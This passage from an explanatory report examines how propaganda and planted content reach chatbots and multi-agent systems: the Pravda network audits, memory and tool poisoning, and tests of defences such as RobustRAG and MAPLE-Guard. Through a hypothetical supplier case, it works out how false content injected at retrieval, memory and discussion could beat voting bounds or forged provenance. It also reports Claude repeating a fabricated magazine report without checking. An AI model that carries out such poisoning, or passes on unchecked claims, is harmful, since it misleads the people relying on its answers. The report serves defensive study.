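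Leaked documents provide more direct evidence of planning by a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. According to Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, a commentary on Bloomberg's reporting, they describe imitation Wikipedias, fake think tanks, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, along with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The documents show what the agency wanted to do, but not whether it met the quotas.

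The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or through a live search. A link to a Pravda page in an answer is evidence only of the live search.

### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard's first audit, in March 2025, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, as summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, tested four chatbots a month later and reached a very different conclusion. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports a small test by the German broadcaster NDR.

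Three further studies from 2026 looked at Russian propaganda more broadly. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) chose subjects that mainstream media had barely covered. The think tank Demos tested claims by a sanctioned Russian foundation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

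| Audit | Answers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, 15 false claims | 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| NDR | 30 queries | 2 named Pravda as a source |
| NewsGuard, April 2026 | 30 from Claude on pro-Kremlin claims | 5 repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 from four assistants | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
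| Demos | 3,000 from five models | About one in six supported the claim |
| GDI | 128 each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the range in results. GDI's figures apply to subjects with almost no reliable coverage, not to ordinary conversations. NewsGuard includes prompts that pose as a propagandist asking for help, and the peer-reviewed study criticizes NewsGuard's first audit for also relying on obscure questions and for confusing repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. The Latvian study and NDR counted sources, but a chatbot can cite a site while rejecting its claims.

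The peer-reviewed study found little overlap between answers that cited Pravda sites and answers that supported false claims. Its figures imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while Copilot gave nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. Counting Pravda links would therefore have missed most of the wrong answers and misidentified Copilot as the chatbot that most often supported false claims.

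All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions on details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of grooming and that the chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which good sources are scarce.

The data void explanation is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate attack. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best to write about topics nobody else covers, and the results would look the same. The researchers accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, and Lawfare describes accidental exposure and deliberate seeding as happening side by side. The false software write-ups exploited the same kind of gap, and the valve maker's false delivery record would too.

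Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in exposure before the Latvian election, which suggests that the differences come mainly from how assistants search rather than from a burst of campaigning. The large gap between languages would also fit this explanation.

NewsGuard reports that Claude has become more vulnerable to pro-Kremlin claims, repeating them in 5 of 30 answers in April 2026, compared with 3 of 45 in a similar audit in May 2025. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two audits tested different claims. The individual answers are more informative than the trend. Claude twice confirmed a made-up report attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*. It cited a Pravda site that it had retrieved and apparently did not check *Le Point*'s own website, a simple step that would have exposed the false claim.

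Blocking the Pravda network's sites may not be enough. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting them in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Both the sites and the posts reached Copilot through retrieval.

These audits show that some chatbots included planted content or propaganda in their answers, but not that it stayed in any system's memory or that a reader acted on it. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The calculation starts by multiplying each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, assuming one visit per person per month. It then uses Google search trends to estimate how many visits concern Ukraine. The total could be far too high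 or too low, and it doesn't measure whether people believed the answers.

### What defenders catalogue

Security teams use shared catalogues of attack techniques to describe incidents consistently. MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps one called ATLAS for AI systems. Microsoft applies two ATLAS labels to the memory buttons, for prompt injection and for poisoning an agent's memory. It adds a third label, from MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks, for the user's click on a malicious link. The company behind the button acted only once, so the number of labels on an incident doesn't show how many injections took place.

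MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers an attacker who alters a tool that an agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or redirecting its output. If someone tampered with the manufacturer's search tool, the searcher could receive false delivery records week after week. The entry shows that defenders take the technique seriously, but it describes what attackers may do and does not report how often they do it.

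### No confirmed case across several stages

None of these investigations documented a coordinated attack at several stages of an agent team's work. Most examined web pages or chatbots that answer one person, so they were very unlikely to find one. The table shows how much the evidence establishes in each case.

| Case | Planted content | Taken in by a system | Persisted | Changed a decision | Stages touched |
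|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory buttons | Found | Only in a demonstration | Only in a demonstration | Not measured | Write-back, with reuse intended |
| Hidden instructions | Found | Only in laboratory tests | On web pages | Not measured | Retrieval |
| Easily altered sources | Not tested | Ordinary pages only | Not measured | Not measured | Retrieval |
| Pravda network | Found | In some answers | On the web | Not measured | Retrieval, and sometimes a missing check |

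Such an attack would be hard to recognise even for someone looking for it. The false page would be on an outside website, the insider's message in a discussion log, and the false lesson in shared memory. An investigator who examined only one of these might find what seemed a complete explanation and stop. The page may also have changed or vanished by then, as had many of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues revisited.

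Finding false content at several stages wouldn't prove that it was injected at each one, since a single injection can spread that far. Similar wording doesn't prove a common plan either. The 31 companies in Microsoft's count used much the same phrases, at least partly because they could get them from the same tools.

The outcome may not look like an attack. A manufacturer that chose a bad supplier would probably blame a weak report or bad luck. Running the agents again might not reveal the attack, since chatbots can answer the same question differently. In the peer-reviewed Pravda study, Gemini's answers to repeated prompts were inconsistent 17% of the time in whether they supported the false claim.

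To confirm a case, an investigator would need saved copies of what each agent read and a record of who wrote each message and memory entry. These records would have to link the page, the insider and the memory entry to the same party. The investigator could then run the task many times with each item removed in turn to see whether the valve maker still won the contract.

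## Tests of defences

Every defence depends on some part of the workflow being sound. A vote among sources works only if enough of them have not been poisoned, and a check on memory entries works only if the system correctly recorded where they came from. An attacker with one entry point may be unable to corrupt the part a defence depends on, but one who can act at several stages may do so at a stage the defence doesn't cover.

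### Outvoting the planted sources

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much any one retrieved passage can influence an answer. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG instead has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages, and say "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant.

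The system then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For short written answers, it extracts keywords, counts each at most once per answer, and keeps the frequent ones. The model writes the final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again, so a planted passage can't gain influence through repetition.

The last step is to certify the result, which means proving that no attack within a stated limit could have changed it. Suppose the system reads k passages and the attacker controls at most k′ of them. The planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the honest passages that remain, the leading answer is safe whenever

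v₁ − v₂ > k′,

because k′ planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The proof holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

In the supplier case, the system might read ten passages, and the manufacturer might assume that an attacker controls at most two. Of the eight honest passages, five say that the valve maker delivers late, one old article says that it delivers on time, and two contain nothing useful. "Late" leads by 4 votes, more than the 2 an attacker could add, so it is safe. If the valve maker gets two false pages into the results, "late" still wins by 5 votes to 3.

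Suppose that some of the ten passages can also come from shared memory, which holds two false records from earlier tasks. These replace two more honest passages, one that reported late deliveries and one that contained nothing useful. The remaining honest passages give 4 votes for "late" and 1 for "on time", but the four false passages add 4 votes for "on time", which wins 5 to 4. Neither the web nor the memory supplied more than two false passages, but together they exceeded the bound on false corroboration because the manufacturer had set it with only the web in mind.

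Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with one planted passage among ten, using pages from Google Search and three older models. With the two smaller models, it certified correct answers for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but for only 26–38% of questions with short written answers. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the defence did much better against the attacks the team ran. In one test with planted false information, RobustRAG raised a model's share of correct answers from 16% to 72% and cut the share giving the attacker's answer from 80% to 15%.

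When five of the ten passages were false, RobustRAG could certify nothing. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method could do better from the passages alone, since even a person could not tell which ones were right. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) defends the assumption that most passages are genuine, arguing that planting and maintaining many false ones costs too much. That seems reasonable for a well-covered subject, but less so for a small valve maker that few people have written about.

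A shortage of honest passages may also explain why later tests found RobustRAG weaker. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), an attack with a single planted document had a success rate of 43% on NQ, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO against a defence of this type, with 100 target questions in each set. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only questions where the honest passages agree by a wide enough margin. By contrast, *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports that the PoisonedRAG attack had a success rate on NQ of 6% against RobustRAG, 3% against the paper's own defence and 38% against an undefended system.

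Some filters can work even when most passages are false, at least when the false passages contradict one another. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested a defence against several groups of planted passages, with each group supporting a different wrong answer. False passages outnumbered genuine ones ten to one, yet the attack succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. In full-process poisoning, however, the false content would presumably support a single answer.

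A report also depends on more than one answer. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) similarly points out that the guarantees for majority voting apply to a single decision, while a retrieval system normally selects several documents. If the manufacturer's report needed three answers, and each had an independent 71% chance of a certificate, the chance that all three had one would be about 36%.

### Judging the sources

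Another approach is to give more weight to sources that seem credible. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes SecureCollaRAG, in which several participants validate knowledge together. The system checks where documents come from and scores their credibility with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items as well as the items themselves. The design is Byzantine-tolerant, meaning it should keep working when some participants lie.

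The abstract reports that the system stays robust when participants hold different kinds of data, but it gives no figures. That condition matters because honest specialists often disagree with everyone else. If only one customer has bought the valve maker's newest product, its complaint will be an outlier, and a system that rewards agreement could give the complaint a low score.

Comparing sources can't correct an error that they share, just as a vote among agents can't correct an error in a record they all read. If the valve maker's false figure had already reached a trade directory that the other sources copied, every participant could check its documents honestly and still approve the figure. An attacker who planted false reports and also influenced the credibility scores would be even harder to catch.

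### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL and FIDES, two defences against prompt injection, rely on the user's request being trustworthy and on the system controlling what the agent does with everything else it reads, so they don't need the sources to be honest. In CaMeL, the system works out from the request which steps to take and how data may pass between them, then checks each tool call against a policy, as Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAPLE-Guard*. FIDES, developed by Microsoft researchers, labels data by how far the system trusts it and how confidential it is. The labels stay with the data as the agent works, and the system enforces rules based on them before allowing an action.

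Suppose the manufacturer asks its agents to find the valve maker's on-time delivery rate and compare it with a target of 95%. If a web page contains an instruction to email the manufacturer's price list to the valve maker, the system can block the email because the request never called for one. If the page instead contains a false claim that the valve maker delivers 98% of its orders on time, the agents extract the figure, compare it with the target and wrongly report that the supplier passes, using only actions that the manufacturer requested.

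The label on the figure would still be useful for showing the reviewer that the number came from an untrusted website, or for preventing the system from signing a contract without a person's approval. But a true complaint on a customer's blog would carry the same label, so the reviewer couldn't use it to decide which of the two to believe. Query anchoring is limited in a similar way, because it can keep a research agent on topic without making its conclusion correct.

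An attack at several stages could also undermine the separation. If the planner is the insider, it may turn an honest request into a misleading plan before any web page enters the process. If the system treats everything in shared memory as trusted, a false claim from the web can enter with an untrusted label and later be retrieved without it. To prevent this, the system would have to keep the label on the claim through write-back and reuse, including in every summary an agent writes.

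### Checking a memory more than once

MAPLE-Guard is a defence for teams whose agents have both private and shared memories. It checks a record at four points:

- When an agent writes a record, the system can accept it, reject it, quarantine it, or store it with a warning that nobody has verified it.
- When an agent searches its memory, the system ranks the matching records by relevance, past usefulness and trust, and keeps risky ones out of the model's input.
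- Before a private record moves into shared memory (promotion), the system applies its strictest test of risk.
- When another agent tries to use a shared record, the system checks that the agent has permission and that the record isn't in quarantine.

The first three checks use a risk score made up of eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

r = 0.24p + 0.20l + 0.14s + 0.14i + 0.12b + 0.10t + 0.04d + 0.02a.

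Here p measures suspicious provenance, and l measures a history of passing between agents or coming from outside. Four scores measure features of the text, with s covering claims about its own success, i wording that resembles an instruction, b ties to a particular answer option, and t possible triggers. The score d measures how much one answer dominates the search results, and a measures distrust of the agent that wrote the record. Fixed rules compute all eight scores without another call to a language model.

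A private record that only states the valve maker's false delivery rate, and that the system correctly marks as external, would score about 0.25 under the published rules, below the 0.34 threshold for promotion to shared memory. A separate rule would keep the record out whatever its score, because the system doesn't promote anything marked as external. That rule depends on the label and doesn't check whether a record is true, so it would also keep out an accurate trade-press report of late deliveries.

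Xiong and colleagues tested MAPLE-Guard with eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, over three rounds of discussion. They measured the share of tasks in which at least half of the benign agents (more than half in two of the settings) answered correctly in the last round. They also measured "retrieval damage", the share of benign agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned record. The two shares don't add up to 100%, and neither measures whether the agents gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

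The next table shows each measure without a defence and then with MAPLE-Guard, averaged over three ways of connecting the agents.

| Tasks and attack | Qwen, tasks correct | Qwen, retrieval damage | Gemma, tasks correct | Gemma, retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, MINJA | 46.7% → 89.5% | 51.4% → 0.3% | 22.0% → 56.2% | 75.1% → 5.8% |
| Long user histories, MemoryGraft | 54.0% → 74.3% | 38.2% → 0.9% | 38.2% → 42.3% | 67.8% → 0.7% |
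| Actions in apps, AgentPoison | 42.5% → 99.8% | 34.7% → 0.2% | 24.1% → 95.3% | 68.8% → 0.0% |
| Common sense, prompt injection | 68.3% → 79.5% | 37.7% → 23.6% | 75.1% → 78.7% | 28.7% → 21.8% |
| Tool use, tool attack | 79.8% → 98.3% | 20.6% → 4.9% | 14.8% → 33.3% | 84.4% → 56.1% |

The improvement was largest against the three attacks designed for memory. In the tool-use tests with Gemma, more than half of the answers were still damaged, and PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions, did better than MAPLE-Guard on both measures. MAPLE-Guard also helped much less in larger teams. It lowered retrieval damage from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50, although those teams contained more attackers.

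In the tests with long user histories, Xiong and colleagues removed each of the four checks in turn. Every removal hurt performance, and removing the promotion check hurt it most. The share of correct tasks fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and retrieval damage rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. This makes sense because promotion exposes the whole team to a record that only one agent could previously read.

Another test compared the full defence with a version that acted only at retrieval but used the same risk score and information. On the app tasks with Gemma, the full version got 88.4% of tasks right with 0.1% retrieval damage, while the retrieval-only version got 65.0% right with 21.6% retrieval damage. This is good evidence for checking a record at several stages, even when the attacker uses only one entry point.

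Much of that advantage, however, depended on the benchmark's answer key, which the full system uses after each task to raise or lower its trust in the records that the agents used. Without this feedback, the share of correct tasks fell to 67.7% and retrieval damage rose to 16.3%, even with all four checks in place. The manufacturer might have to wait months for such feedback, until it learned whether a supplier was reliable.

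This feedback could also reward an attack like MIMPA, because the system trusts a record more when the team succeeds after using it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a successful task doesn't prove every record used was helpful.

The researchers list other limitations. An attacker who could forge provenance, or keep each record below the thresholds, might get past the checks. They also tested only one attack on each set of tasks, so the results don't show how the defence would compare across entry points. In the common-sense tests, the system used the attackers' known roles to set some initial trust values, which no real company could do.

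### Removing what a false record left behind

Suppose the manufacturer discovers the false delivery record and deletes it. By then, the planner may have written a summary saying that delivery is not a concern, and another agent may have stored a lesson that the valve maker's own figures are reliable. Neither entry contains the original number, so a search for it would miss both, and the agents could repeat the mistake.

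To find these entries, the system must record how each one came about. *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents this history as a graph. Each memory record is a point, and an arrow runs from it to any later record that an agent copied or derived from it. In the supplier case, arrows would lead from the web page to the delivery record, then to the summary and the lesson.

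The defence first scores each record's source for past reliability and for consistency with other knowledge. A trained model then separates normal records from suspicious ones. The system prioritises repairs by how likely a record is to be poisoned, how far its influence has spread and how much it conflicts with the agents' knowledge. It can isolate a record, rewrite it or weaken its connections to other records.

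Liu and colleagues tested the defence in simulated robot tasks with 12,000 poisoned records in a collection of about 214,000. It reduced the share of runs with seriously wrong behaviour from 15.6% to 2.3%, and the average distance the poison travelled from 3.8 steps to 1.4. When poisoned records made up 10% of the memory, the defence reduced wrong behaviour from 24.5% to 4.8%, but the remaining rate was more than twice that in the first test.

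The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and some of its details are inconsistent. For instance, it reports that poison reached as many as 11 agents, although each scenario had only four to eight. In one of the attacks, several agents planted false memories that supported one another, which is close to false corroboration between insiders. Liu and colleagues say that the defence withstood this attack but give no separate figures for it. Their threat model also includes attackers who partly know the defence, but they report no results for such attackers.

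The rewriting step uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. This may make the record look more normal without looking up the correct fact. A rewritten delivery record could still be wrong, and the error might be harder to spot.

Deleting every record downstream of a false one would also discard accurate information. A summary of the valve maker, for example, may depend on the false delivery figure and on three accurate facts about its finances. The system would do better to rebuild the summary from the remaining evidence, which it can do only if it kept that evidence. It would still miss any record in which an agent used the false claim without citing it, because the graph would have no arrow connecting the two.

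### The costs of protection

Defences can reject useful information. With no attack, one version of RobustRAG lowered accuracy on recent news questions from 69% to 62%, though another version raised it to 71%. The losses were larger for long answers. In a biography-writing test, one model's score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2.

RobustRAG also makes it harder to connect facts from different passages. A model that reads each passage separately may not link complaints under the valve maker's former name to its current one. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require such connections, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

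MAPLE-Guard's effect on unattacked tasks was mostly small. The share of tasks done correctly fell by 1.5 percentage points on general knowledge with both models and by 1.4 points on long histories with Gemma, but rose in the other seven cases. When a memory is large, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 2.3%, which in their collection would mean wrongly flagging more than 4,600 honest records.

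Checking also takes time. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system, depending on the task and the version. In the slowest case, an answer took 1.68 seconds instead of 0.46. The delay hardly matters for one supplier report, but a research agent might repeat the process hundreds of times. MAPLE-Guard needs no extra model calls. It used 28% to 35% less text in a test with five tasks from each of two benchmarks, but Xiong and colleagues didn't show that it was faster.

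The most serious drawback of these defences may be their dependence on provenance records, which must also be protected. MAPLE-Guard needs accurate records of who wrote each entry, and memory repair needs accurate links between entries. Provenance tagging for research agents and the record of claims that Xie and colleagues tested depend on similar information. If an attacker can change this information, a planted entry may appear to come from a trusted source, and the repair system may remove legitimate entries instead.

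### Defences against a coordinated attack

None of these tests covers an attacker who injects false knowledge at several stages as part of one plan. RobustRAG faced false passages only at retrieval. MAPLE-Guard faced three malicious agents at once, but each set of tasks used a single kind of attack. Liu and colleagues included false memories that supported one another, but all of them entered through memory. Ahn and Chang's auditor came closer because it faced MIMPA's two injections, but both entered through discussion.

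Combining defences should help if they fail for different reasons. When Xiong and colleagues used MAPLE-Guard and PIGuard together in the tests on long histories with Gemma, the share of correct tasks was 69.6%, compared with 42.3% for MAPLE-Guard alone and 55.4% for PIGuard alone. Retrieval damage was 1.7%, between the 0.7% and 4.1% measured when each defence was used alone.

That result came from an attack that wasn't designed to defeat both defences. Suppose a retrieval filter and a write-back check each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both use the same provenance record and the attacker can forge it, they may miss the same attacks, and as many as 10% could get through.
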